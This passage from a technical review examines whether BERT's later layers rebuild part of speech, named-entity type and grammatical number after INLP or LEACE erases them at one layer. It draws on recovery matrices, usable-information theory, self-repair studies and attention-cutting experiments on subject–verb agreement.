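They also don't describe a random-direction control for the matrix, although they used one when testing word prediction. So we can't tell how much of the 46-point drop comes from losing part of speech and how much from losing other information that INLP removed with it. INLP removed 264 directions at the last layer, about a third of the space. In Jiang's bracket task, where the vectors had 128 numbers, the model's task accuracy began to fall when more than 32 random directions, a quarter of the space, were removed. That was a different model and measurement, but it suggests that a control at this scale would be worth running. The drop would then be measured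 from the accuracy at layer $j$ after random removal at layer $i$, instead of from the unedited model's accuracy.

General damage is less of a problem for interpreting the high recovery after early removal, because it can lower a later probe's score but is unlikely to raise it much. If anything, BERT's ability to recover part of speech after early removal may be greater than 79 to 91%.

### Masked words: the trend reverses

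When the words were masked, BERT recovered part of speech less well after it was removed from the lower layers than from the upper ones. In the most striking case, Elazar and colleagues removed it from layer 2, and probes on the rest of the layers scored only between 32.7% and 42.1%, against a majority baseline of 31.76%.

This range covers a whole row, layers 3 to 12, so it includes the last layer. A probe there scored 84.40% before the edit and at most 42.1% after it. BERT had therefore recovered between 2% and 20% of what was readable at its last layer before the edit, even though ten layers had processed the vectors since then.

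This conversion would be wrong for the lower layers in the row, because a masked word's part of speech is hard to read there even in the unedited model. If the original decodability at layer 4 were, hypothetically, 50%, a score of 42.1% there would mean a recovered fraction of 57%, while the same score at layer 12 means 20%. A score of 32.7% would mean almost no recovery at either layer. Working out how much each layer recovered therefore requires comparing each cell of the row with the unedited model's accuracy in the same column.

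The paper gives only the direction of the trend, not accuracies, for removal from the upper layers with the words masked, so we can't estimate the fraction recovered in that case from the ranges it quotes.

When part of speech was removed early, roughly 79 to 91% of it was readable at the last layer if the word was visible. If the word was masked, at most 20% was readable there after removal at layer 2. Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing experiments between the two settings, because they didn't control for factors such as the number of directions removed. Their warning is about word prediction, but it applies here too. For part of speech, though, the number removed at the last layer was similar, with 264 directions for visible words and 240 for masked ones. Unless the numbers were very different at layer 2, they alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The obvious difference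 between the settings is that a visible word is a strong clue to its part of speech, and a mask token isn't.

### Named entities and phrase boundaries

For the other three properties, Elazar and colleagues describe where recovery was poor but don't quote any accuracies. The table shows, for each, the part of the network where removal did the most lasting damage.

| Property | Word visible | Word masked |
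|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | Upper layers | Lower layers |
| Named-entity type | Upper layers | Lower layers |
| Phrase start | Upper layers | Upper layers |
| Phrase end | Upper layers | Lower and upper layers, more than the middle |

With the words visible, all four properties were harder to recover after removal from the upper layers. With the words masked, there was no consistent trend. The pattern reversed for part of speech and named-entity type but stayed the same for phrase start, while phrase end was recovered best after removal from the middle layers. Of these two reversals, the paper reports accuracies only for part of speech.

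The named-entity result calls for particular caution because the range between the majority baseline and the last layer's original decodability is small, only 4.6 points when the words are masked. INLP's stopping rule allows decodability to remain one point above the baseline. That point is less than 2% of the range for part of speech, but 13% for visible named entities and 22% for masked ones. In the masked case, an edit could pass the stopping rule and still leave about a fifth of the readable information in place, which would then look like recovery when a later layer is probed. The trend for named entities may be real, but it rests on differences of a few points at most.

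Phrase boundaries are easier to measure because they have a range of about 25 points. For phrase end, however, INLP removed 22 directions at the last layer when the words were visible and 52 when they were masked. The stronger edit in the masked setting could therefore explain some of the difference between the two settings.

INLP itself introduces some random variation. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the differences between their results and the original ones largely to random factors such as the starting weights of INLP's classifiers, which affect how many rounds it needs. The number of directions removed varied much less for coarse part of speech than for fine. Each row of a recovery matrix depends on one INLP run, and Elazar and colleagues report no repeated runs for the matrices. Small differences between neighbouring rows may therefore be due to chance.

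Elazar and colleagues also note that, in the matrices, probes at later layers occasionally scored higher after the researchers neutralised a property at some layers, apparently higher than without the edit. The recovered fraction would then be above 1. They take this as a sign that their classifiers can rely on features that merely correlate with the labels. In the first version of the study, *When Bert Forgets How To POS* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues gave the same ranges but did not mention the higher scores.

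Both versions leave open whether the recovery patterns have anything to do with which layers use the information.

### Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment

The figures above have apparently gone six years without an independent check. As of October 2026, no one seems to have directly repeated these matrices, whether with LEACE, on a decoder-only (GPT-style) model or in another language. The closest study, by Lasri and colleagues, also used BERT-base but examined a different property, grammatical number, and used a different measure. Finding no repetition is weak evidence that none exists, because a search could easily miss a matrix like this in the appendix of a paper on something else.

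Dobrzeniecka and colleagues came close to replicating the experiment, but they compared the removal methods at the last layer, where no later layer remains to probe. They also couldn't get the data for named entities and phrase boundaries, because the original researchers couldn't share it. Six of the eight matrices may therefore be impossible to reproduce exactly. The other two, which have the clearest results, could be redone because the data splits for part of speech are available.

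Repeating the experiment with LEACE would be the most useful, because LEACE needs to remove at most 11 dimensions for 12 part-of-speech labels. If the drops after late removal shrank from 46 points to, say, 15, most of the original loss would have come from INLP removing other information along with part of speech. If the drops stayed the same, it would be much harder to attribute them to INLP.

The paper that introduced *LEACE* attributes the single-layer editing in earlier work to a limitation of INLP, which reduces a model's output to gibberish when applied at many layers. LEACE does little enough damage that it can be applied at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Scrubbing removes whatever the next layer rebuilds, so it prevents recovery rather than measuring it.

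*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes scrubbing syntactic features from models for translation and semantic parsing (turning sentences into logical formulas), then training linear probes on the encoder's last layer. The most accurate probe reached only 9.7%. The models, labels and accuracy measure all differ from those in the BERT experiment, so this figure isn't directly comparable to BERT's 79 to 91%. It is consistent with the idea that single-layer edits don't last because later layers can rebuild what was removed.

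Two other studies edited individual layers or groups of layers without tracking how much of the removed property later layers recovered. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied LEACE at each of BERT-base's 12 layers to remove negation, sentiment and entailment. To estimate how much each edit removed, it measured how far the distance shrank between pairs of inputs that differ only in the property. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022) used INLP on translation models to study idioms. The researchers chose which layers to edit partly because higher layers could restore what had been removed lower down. Editing the lower layers generally changed the translations most effectively, while including the sixth layer was harmful. The results varied considerably between languages, so BERT's English results may not hold for other languages.

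The closest thing to a recovery measurement in a decoder-only model concerns memorised text rather than a linguistic property. Rupa and Andy trained probes on Pythia-70M, which has six layers, to tell memorised passages from paraphrases, and tested them on passages the probes hadn't seen. To exclude differences that any two paraphrases would show, they subtracted the accuracy of probes that separated two sets of unmemorised text. At layer 4 the remaining gap was 0.643. Removing one direction there reduced the gap to 0.161, but it partly recovered by layer 6. So a deleted signal can partly return within two layers in a GPT-style model as well. But a quarter of the signal had survived the edit at layer 4, and Jiang found that removing a single direction removes too little, so some of the later signal may never have been removed.

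## How can later layers rebuild what was deleted?

At first sight, recovery should be impossible. The layers after $i$ compute everything from the edited vectors, and a basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, says that computation can't add information. Write $\tilde H_i$ for all the vectors of a sentence right after the edit, $H_j$ for the vectors at a later layer, and $Z$ for the labels. Then

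$$I(Z;H_j)\;\le\; I(Z;\tilde H_i)$$

where $I$ is Shannon's mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a probe finds part of speech at layer 9 after a deletion at layer 5, the information must still have been in layer 5's vectors after the edit. The deletion was incomplete.

The edit may not have deleted any information in Shannon's sense. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assume that BERT never gives two tokens exactly the same vector. They consider this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. Under this assumption, each vector identifies its sentence, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about part of speech as the sentence does. Similar reasoning applies after a projection. Two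 different vectors become identical only if they differ solely along the removed directions, as the noun and the verb in the two-number example did, and that would be a rare coincidence with hundreds of dimensions left.

### Information that a linear probe can use

Shannon's measure allows for any computation, however difficult. An encrypted message therefore counts as fully informative even to someone who has no practical way of decrypting it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's abilities into account. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and let $f[X](Z)$ be the probability that a classifier $f$ gives to the correct label after seeing $X$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

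$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Z)\big]$$

V-information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with $H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid\varnothing)$, the lowest loss without seeing $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Z)=H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid X)$$

V-information equals Shannon's mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear classifiers, V-information is zero exactly when the vectors are linearly guarded.

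The data processing inequality doesn't hold for V-information, so computation can increase it. In Xu and colleagues' example, someone who can read English but can't break codes learns almost nothing from an encrypted message and a great deal from the decrypted one, although decryption adds no Shannon information. BERT's later layers can help a linear probe in the same way. Recovery is a rise in linear V-information between layer $i$ and layer $j$, which the probe accuracies in the recovery matrices roughly measure.

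Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weaker probe underestimates the mutual information. That advice suits their question, but an ideal probe would find the same information at every layer and so could not detect recovery. They acknowledge that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

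### One word's vector and the whole sentence

The inequality applies to the full set of vectors at layer $i$, including the special tokens that Elazar and colleagues left unedited, but not to each position separately. For example, a masked word's part of speech becomes readable because attention brings in clues from the other tokens, which raises both the Shannon information and the V-information in that word's vector.

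A recovered property may therefore have either remained in the word's own vector, in a form the probe couldn't read, or come from the vectors of other tokens.

### Nonlinear traces in the word's own vector

Suppose a layer's vectors have the form $(a,b,ab)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A word is a noun if $ab=1$ and a verb if $ab=-1$. The class means are $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,-1)$, so mean projection and LEACE both remove the third number.

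| Class | Before the edit | After the edit | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Noun | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, −1, 0) | 2 |
| Verb | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 0) | 0 |
| Verb | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 0) | 0 |

After the edit, both classes have mean $(0,0,0)$, so no linear classifier has lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. Linear V-information is therefore 0 bits, but Shannon information is still 1 bit because $a$ and $b$ together determine the class.

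A feed-forward block can restore the third number. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units compute the two terms in the last column, and the block adds them, subtracts 1 and writes the result into the third position. This gives $1$ for nouns and $-1$ for verbs, the same values the edit deleted. A new linear probe gets every word right, and linear V-information is back to 1 bit. BERT's feed-forward blocks use GELU, a smoother function than ReLU, which works almost as well here. The two terms add up to 1.91 for nouns, instead of 2, and still to 0 for verbs.

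LayerNorm can also turn a nonlinear trace into a linear one. Suppose an edit leaves four nouns with the vectors $(3,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and four verbs with $(-3,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Both classes average $(0,1)$. Dividing each vector by its length, which is roughly what LayerNorm does, shrinks the long vectors more than the short ones. The first number then averages −0.29 for nouns and 0.29 for verbs, so the class means are no longer equal. BERT applies LayerNorm twice in every layer, so some recovery might need no learned computation.

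Real edits leave such traces, as the tests for gender in word vectors showed. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that linear probes failed right after LEACE was applied in a vision model, but a nonlinear probe still worked. The linear probes worked again within two layers. However, the model had kept training with the edit in place, so it could have learned to get around it.

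A researcher could test for this route in BERT by first training a nonlinear probe on the edited vectors at layer $i$. If the probe can't beat the baseline, a nonlinear trace is unlikely to be the source of the recovery. A probe that does beat it shows that the trace exists, but later layers may not be using it. A stronger test would remove the nonlinear information too and check whether recovery shrinks. Elazar and colleagues expected that nonlinear methods could one day replace INLP in their experiments, and several now exist. *MANCE* (2026) describes one, IGBP, which repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the vectors towards its decision boundary.

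Stronger removal can again cause general damage. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces LEOPARD, a projection method that makes a property steadily harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions. If recovery dropped after such an edit, the experimenter would still need a random-direction control to check whether general damage caused the drop.

### A feature that linear probes missed

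In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a case where a feature seemed to be gone but was still present. They trained small networks to compress 16 numbers into 4 and then reconstruct the original 16. Each of the 16 was a separate feature that was absent (zero) 90% of the time. Because they generated the inputs themselves, they knew exactly how much each feature contributed to the compressed vector.

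They trained the networks to stop outputting one feature, B, while keeping the encoder (the part that compresses) fixed. They then unfroze the encoder and trained it only on the other 15 outputs, with B still present in the inputs. The length of B's contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. B was independent of the other features, so it could only interfere with their reconstruction, and training reduced that interference. When the researchers instead set B to zero in the inputs during this stage, its contribution kept its full length.

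They then tested whether probes could detect B from the compressed vector. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a probe ranks a random input with B above a random input without it, so 0.5 is what guessing would score. The tree-based probe combines many small decision trees and can learn nonlinear patterns.

| Stage | Linear probe | Tree-based probe | Tree-based probe, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
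| Before unfreezing the encoder | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| After training the other outputs, B in the inputs | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| After training the other outputs, B set to zero | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |

The linear probe could no longer find B, but the tree-based probe still could. A noise test suggests that the remaining signal was faint. Samanta and colleagues added random noise at 10% of the compressed numbers' typical size before suppression. The noise barely affected the tree-based probe while B's contribution was intact, but reduced its accuracy to chance once that contribution had shrunk.

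The experiment provides little evidence about how BERT recovers properties. The networks were tiny, and the researchers describe the tree-based analysis as exploratory. Training had also weakened the feature, whereas a recovery experiment removes it by projection. No later layers turned the trace back into something a linear probe could read.

The noise test could be useful for BERT, though. A researcher could add noise to the edited vectors at layer $i$, small enough that it wouldn't change probe accuracy in the unedited model, and repeat the measurement at later layers. If the later layers no longer recovered the property, they had probably been amplifying a faint trace of it. If they still recovered it, they were using a more robust signal, such as the identity of the word.

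### Recomputing the property from word identity

A vector may still identify a word even when a linear probe can no longer read the word's part of speech from it. BERT correctly identified most visible words after either INLP or LEACE deleted part of speech from its last layer.

Knowing the word usually determines its part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues measured this with nonlinear probes and multilingual BERT. In English text with 16 tags, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. Knowing only the word lowered this to 0.64 bits, and a probe using BERT's vector lowered it to 0.23. Word identity alone accounts for 88% of the reduction they achieved with BERT. In Tamil, knowing the word removed only half of the uncertainty, but the training set had just 6,329 tokens, so many of the test words were probably new to the probe.

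A feed-forward block can act as a lookup table. One hidden unit might respond strongly only when its input resembles the vector for *the*, and then add the direction for determiners. BERT-base has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens but only 3,072 hidden units per feed-forward block, so a block can't have a separate unit for every word. That would matter little for determiners, which are few and frequent, but a unit for nouns would have to respond to something that many nouns share. If lookup drives recovery, we might expect recovery to work better for function words such as *the* and *from* than for rarer nouns.

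Looking up each word's tag is also a nonlinear computation. If the four rows in the example above are four different words, the block that restored the third number has in effect looked up their tags. Whether a general rule could replace the lookup depends on whether the members of a class still share some feature after the edit. If every noun lies far from the origin and every verb lies close to it, one rule handles both familiar and unfamiliar words, but if each word has kept only its own identifying vector, the model has to learn the tags word by word.

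A researcher could distinguish a shared trace from word lookup by training a nonlinear probe at the removal layer on some words and testing it on words absent from training. Good accuracy on the new words would point to a shared trace. If accuracy fell sharply on them but stayed high for familiar words in new sentences, the probe would be relying on word identity. Ambiguous words such as *repair* offer another test, since lookup should recover the property much less accurately for them than for *the*.

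Masking a word blocks this route for that word. This fits the finding that, after early removal, BERT recovers part of speech much less well when the word is masked. The comparison can't prove that lookup is responsible, because masking also changes everything the model computes at that position.

### Getting the property from other tokens

When a word is masked, the clues BERT used to infer its part of speech may still be available after the edit. In *The engineers from Oslo [mask] the old bridge*, the plural noun before the gap and the determiner after it make a verb likely. Even if the edit has also removed part of speech from the neighbouring words' vectors, those vectors may still encode which words they represent. A later attention head can copy these clues to the masked position, where the feed-forward block can combine them into a new estimate of the part of speech. There is direct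 evidence that information about grammatical number moves between words in this way.

Later layers might also recover the property from the unedited special tokens, but these are probably a limited source when the words are visible. An attention head copies the same value vector from a special token to every word in the sentence and varies only the weight. This makes it easy to pass on a fact about the whole sentence, but harder to give each of eight words its own tag, since the words' vectors would have to combine the shared information with something that distinguishes the words, such as their positions.

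When each sentence has only one masked word, a special token needs to store only one fact, such as "the missing word is probably a verb". But the token can't have supplied much information after removal at layer 2, because the later layers recovered so little.

The direct test is to stop the word under study from attending to other tokens after layer $i$ and see whether recovery disappears. Blocking attention only to the special tokens, or editing them along with the words, would show how much the special tokens contribute. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which tests how language models recover from corrupted inputs, uses a gentler method that replaces a head's attention weights with a uniform average over the current and earlier tokens. The head still moves information but no longer draws more from some tokens than others. In BERT, the average would run over the whole sentence.

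Probing twice within each layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward block, would also help. If the property is already readable after attention, it probably came from other tokens, though LayerNorm could have contributed. If it appears only after the feed-forward block, the block must have computed it from what was already in the vector, which may include clues that attention had just added.

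### Correlated features

A new probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the property rather than the property itself. Suppose that half of the words are nouns and half are verbs, and that 60% of the nouns but only 10% of the verbs follow a determiner. A probe that detects only whether the previous word is a determiner would label 60% of the nouns and 90% of the verbs correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. If the unedited probe scored 100%, the recovered fraction would be 50%, even though the vector contains only a record of the previous word.

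LEACE removes the useful part of that record at layer $i$, but one attention head that attends to the previous word can restore it at layer $i+1$, where a new probe learns to use it.

One way to detect this is to hold the correlated feature constant. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fits a separate linear probe within each class of a second label, and reports that a property can be nearly unreadable overall yet readable within those classes. The same procedure could test recovery in BERT. If every word in a group follows *the*, a record of the previous word can't help a probe distinguish them, so a probe that still beats the baseline for that group must be using something else.

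Another check is to apply the old probe for layer $j$, trained on the unedited model, to the edited run. If it works, the later layers have written the property along its usual directions, and the new probe is less likely to be using a substitute. If only the new probe works, it may be using a substitute, or the later layers may have encoded the property differently.

### Do later layers respond to the damage?

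None of these routes requires BERT to detect that something is missing. The feed-forward block in the three-number example writes $ab$ into the third position whether or not an edit has removed it. In the unedited model, the block adds $ab$ to the number already there. A head that gathers clues from neighbouring words may likewise do so for every sentence.

However, some components change what they contribute when another part of the model is damaged. Researchers have studied this mainly through ablation, replacing the output of a component, such as an attention head, with zeros, an average, or its output on an unrelated text. Self-repair occurs when later components offset part of the ablation's effect.

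McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They then measured each later layer's direct effect, or how much its output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. When they ablated attention at layer 18 for one prompt, attention at layer 20 contributed more than before. Across the dataset, changes in later components restored about 70% of the score lost by ablating attention at the middle layers.

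In some of these changes, another attention layer contributed more. In the others, late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the preferred answer's score lowered it less. The second kind of change doesn't necessarily replace any lost computation. Suppose one component adds $x$ to the score and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$.

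McGrath and colleagues had ablated entire layers on one type of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B and for several other models. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Many later heads showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, later components might offset almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another.

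Part of the effect came from LayerNorm. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, and LayerNorm then scales up what is left, including other components' support for the correct token. For one head in Pythia-160M, this happened on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's contribution at around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the self-repair in one place and of the head's direct effect in another, and they warn against treating it as precise. They also found that much of the rest often came from a few feed-forward neurons, which differed between prompts and subtracted less after the ablation.

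Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first one to do it may also signal that it is done. Ablating that head would also remove the signal, so a later head would do the job as a true backup. They consider the idea speculative and note that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

Studies disagree about how much of self-repair is a response to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent compensation is opposition that already exists in the undamaged model. In a task where the model must choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence, all seven heads that fitted the paper's account were of this kind. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backups among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Ranking the heads by their importance in the intact model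 hardly separated the eight known backups from the others (AUROC 0.60). Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed identified most of the backups (AUROC 0.94).

Both effects can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. In response, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backup heads barely changed the backups, so they were probably responding to an indirect effect of the ablation.

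This research gives only indirect evidence about recovery, because ablating a component is different from deleting a property. Ablating one head leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, so a probe at the same layer may still predict part of speech perfectly, in which case later layers have nothing to recover. A projection, however, removes the property from the vector regardless of which component put it there.

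The outcome measures differ too. A score can return to normal because LayerNorm rescales the vector or because a later neuron stops subtracting from the score, and neither makes a grammatical property readable again. McGrath and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the Hydra effect restores the missing features or only the output, and Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation. Their results show that later components can change their contributions after damage, but not that BERT does this when it recovers part of speech.

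A researcher could run the same sentences through BERT with and without the deletion at layer $i$, and measure how much each later attention step and feed-forward block adds along the directions that encode part of speech. If a component adds the same amount in both runs, it would have supplied the property anyway, and the deletion only makes its contribution visible. If it adds more in the run with the deletion, it is responding to the deletion. The published recovery matrices don't show which case applies because they record only the probe's accuracy at the end.

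## Where does grammatical number come back from in subject–verb agreement?

Grammatical number is easier to trace through BERT than part of speech, because we know which word it should come from. In *The boy that holds the keys [mask] to the movies*, the hidden verb is *goes*, which is singular because its subject, *boy*, is singular. The nearest noun, *keys*, is plural, so a model that copied the number of the nearest noun would get the verb wrong. BERT passes the number agreement task on this sentence if it gives *goes* a higher probability than *go*. Lasri and colleagues call the subject noun the cue and the masked verb the target.

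Before the first layer, linear probes at the verb's position predicted the verb's number no better than guessing, but by the middle layers they predicted it almost perfectly. Attention must therefore have brought the number in from other words. If a researcher erases the number at the verb's position, attention in later layers may be able to bring it in again.

### Erasing number at one word

Lasri and colleagues ran BERT-base on Wikipedia sentences from a dataset by Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), which marks the subject and the verb in each sentence. At every layer they fitted INLP separately to nouns, visible verbs and masked verbs. They then edited only one word's vector, either the subject noun's or the masked verb's.

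They used new linear probes at later layers to measure how much information about grammatical number was readable at the verb's position, whichever of the two words they had edited. They also measured agreement accuracy, or how often BERT still chose the right verb form. Where number stayed unreadable at the verb's position, agreement accuracy fell too. The paper's text gives no individual values from the recovery matrices, but its appendix gives the agreement loss for every removal layer, shown here in percentage points. Layer 0 is the word embeddings, before any attention.

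| Removal layer | Directions removed at the verb | Agreement loss | Directions removed at the noun | Agreement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 17 | 32 |
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 51 | 32 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 33 | 27 |
| 3 | 26 | 1 | 70 | 29 |
| 4 | 30 | 1 | 22 | 28 |
| 5 | 17 | 0 | 37 | 29 |
| 6 | 21 | 1 | 48 | 22 |
| 7 | 44 | 0 | 52 | 9 |
| 8 | 24 | 0 | 64 | 4 |
| 9 | 22 | 9 | 39 | 0 |
| 10 | 22 | 29 | 22 | 0 |
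| 11 | 26 | 33 | 39 | 0 |
| 12 | 33 | 23 | 26 | 0 |

The 4-point loss at the verb in layer 0 was not due to number, because there was no number information there to remove. Removing one random direction there caused a 3-point loss. From layer 1 to layer 8, erasing number at the verb caused a loss of at most 1 point.

These edits did remove information about number. In layers 1 to 12, they lowered a probe's accuracy at the edited position by 30 to 42 points for masked verbs and 37 to 43 points for nouns. Probes had identified the nouns' number almost perfectly before the edits, so this left them at roughly 57 to 63%, not far above chance. Removing as many random directions in those layers lowered probe accuracy by at most 2 points and agreement by at most 1.

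### When the verb can still get its number back

If we erase number at the verb in layer 5, the vector for *boy* is untouched, and attention in later layers can still carry its number to the verb's position. An edit at layer 11 leaves only one layer for this, and BERT loses 33 points. Erasing number at the noun instead removes the verb's main source if done early, but makes no difference if done late, because the verb's position already has the number. Lasri and colleagues conclude that the noun passes on its number in the first eight layers and that the verb's position stops acquiring it in the last three.

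BERT's last few layers can still restore number at the verb, though they apparently don't have to in an unedited sentence. Erasing the noun's number at layer 9 did not reduce performance, so BERT no longer needs the noun by then, but attention may still be reading from it. Erasing number at the verb had no effect at layer 8 and reduced performance by only 9 points at layer 9, compared with 33 at layer 11, so BERT avoided about three quarters of the layer 11 loss. If transfer had ended at layer 8, erasing the verb's number there would have done permanent damage.

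Erasing number at both the noun and the verb in layer 8 would show where later layers recover it from. If this ruined agreement, the noun had supplied the number. If agreement survived, the number came from other words or from a nonlinear trace in the verb's vector. The published experiments edit only one of the two positions at a time, so they can't rule out such a trace. But an explanation based on a trace alone would have to account for why BERT completely repairs an edit at layer 8 but hardly repairs one at layer 10.

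The noun column also suggests when most of the transfer happens. An edit at layer 5 affects what layers 6 to 12 can read from the noun and causes a 29-point drop. An edit at layer 7 affects only layers 8 to 12 and causes a 9-point drop. The 20-point difference is due to what layers 6 and 7 read. The paper's introduction places the transfer between layers 3 and 8, though Lasri and colleagues later concede that the layers are difficult to pinpoint from these edits.

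Some information about grammatical number reaches the verb's position much earlier. Erasing it there in layer 1 lowered probe accuracy by 33 points, so a good deal of it must have been detectable after one layer. Editing the noun at layer 5 leaves this early information in place, yet agreement still falls by 29 points. The number information that a probe can detect at the verb's position by then is apparently not enough for BERT to choose the verb form.

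The harm done by early edits to the noun is more surprising. *Boy* and *boys* are different tokens, so a feed-forward block could in principle look up the word and restore its number, as may happen with the part of speech of visible words. If layers 2 to 5 did this after an edit at layer 1, layers 6 and 7 could pass the number on. The 32-point loss suggests that layers 2 to 5 mostly don't restore number, or that they restore it in a form that later attention heads don't read. Probing the noun in the later layers would distinguish these possibilities, but the published matrices cover only the verb's position.

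### Cutting attention to the noun

To test the route more directly, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention instead of erasing number. Let $A^{\ell,h}$ be the table of attention weights for head $h$ in layer $\ell$, with a row for each word that reads and a column for each word it reads from. They multiplied it, entry by entry, by a table $M^\ell$ of ones and zeros:

$$\hat A^{\ell,h} = A^{\ell,h}\circ M^\ell$$

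One version put a single zero in the verb's row and the noun's column, which stopped the verb's position from attending directly to the noun. The other zeroed the noun's whole column, so no position could attend to the noun. The study applied each cut to all 12 heads, over every possible range of consecutive layers.

Cutting a single layer had almost no effect in either version, evidently because neighbouring layers can perform the same function. Over longer ranges of layers, cutting only the direct route caused a loss of about 10 points, and cutting layers 6 to 10 was enough to produce nearly all of that loss. Cutting all attention to the noun caused a loss of up to about 40 points, which was largest for layers 2 to 8. Other words in the sentence, such as *this* or *these* before a noun, can indicate the verb's number, but they don't make up for losing access to the noun.

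The gap between 10 and 40 points shows that grammatical number can reach the verb through other words. It might move from *boy* to *holds* or *the* in one layer, and from there to the verb's position in a later one. Lasri and colleagues conclude that BERT passes on most of the information this way.

Blocking the verb from attending to the noun lowered BERT's accuracy by only 10 points, so the indirect route, through other words that attend to the noun, was enough to preserve most of the accuracy. This doesn't show which route BERT normally uses more, because the experiment didn't test the reverse, which would block the other words from attending to the noun while letting the verb read it directly. If that also lowered accuracy by only 10 points, either route would be nearly sufficient alone.

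*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) makes this missing cut on a different task, where a language model has to copy a name from its context. The position that produced the answer could still attend to the name, but the words in between couldn't. For two of the five prompt templates, attention to the name in late layers then fell sharply, and the words in between needed only one or two layers of attention to the name to pick up the information required for copying. So words in between may help a later position find the right word, as well as carry information from it. BERT's attention to a subject could depend on them in the same way, but the experiment doesn't test agreement.

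The 40-point loss from cutting attention to the noun also calls for some caution. It exceeds the largest loss from erasing number, 33 points, perhaps because INLP leaves some usable number information behind. But the cut also hides everything else about the noun, and the formula doesn't rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, so a head that normally attends mainly to the noun produces a much smaller output. Lasri and colleagues don't report a control that cuts attention to another word. They do report a smaller loss when the noun and verb were further apart, which they relate to the many heads that attend mainly to nearby words.

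### Which words in between?

Probes can find the subject's number in the vectors of all the words in such sentences. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023), in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, used causal interventions to test which of these copies BERT uses, and found that it uses only those in the subject and in words that agree with it. In the example, BERT would use the copy in *holds* but not the one in *keys*. This narrows down what the attention cuts could have blocked, since a word such as *the* may hold number information that a probe can read but that BERT never uses for the verb.

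Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, compared two kinds of sentence that differ in exactly this respect:

- *The author that admires the teachers is happy.* The embedded verb *admires* agrees with *author*, so it also reveals the subject's number.
- *The author that the teachers admire is happy.* Here *admire* agrees with *teachers*, and only *author* reveals the subject's number.

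They masked *is* and tried to make BERT treat the subject as having the opposite number. With INLP, they found $k$ perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$ that encode the subject's number, then changed each edited vector $h$ to

$$\tilde h = h-\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{k}(b_j^\top h)\,b_j$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the ordinary projection that erases the number component, and $\alpha=2$ mirrors it. The reported results use 8 directions and $\alpha=5$, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. Flipping gives a clearer result than erasing. If accuracy falls to 50%, BERT has lost the number information, but if it falls to 0%, BERT is using the false number to choose the verb.

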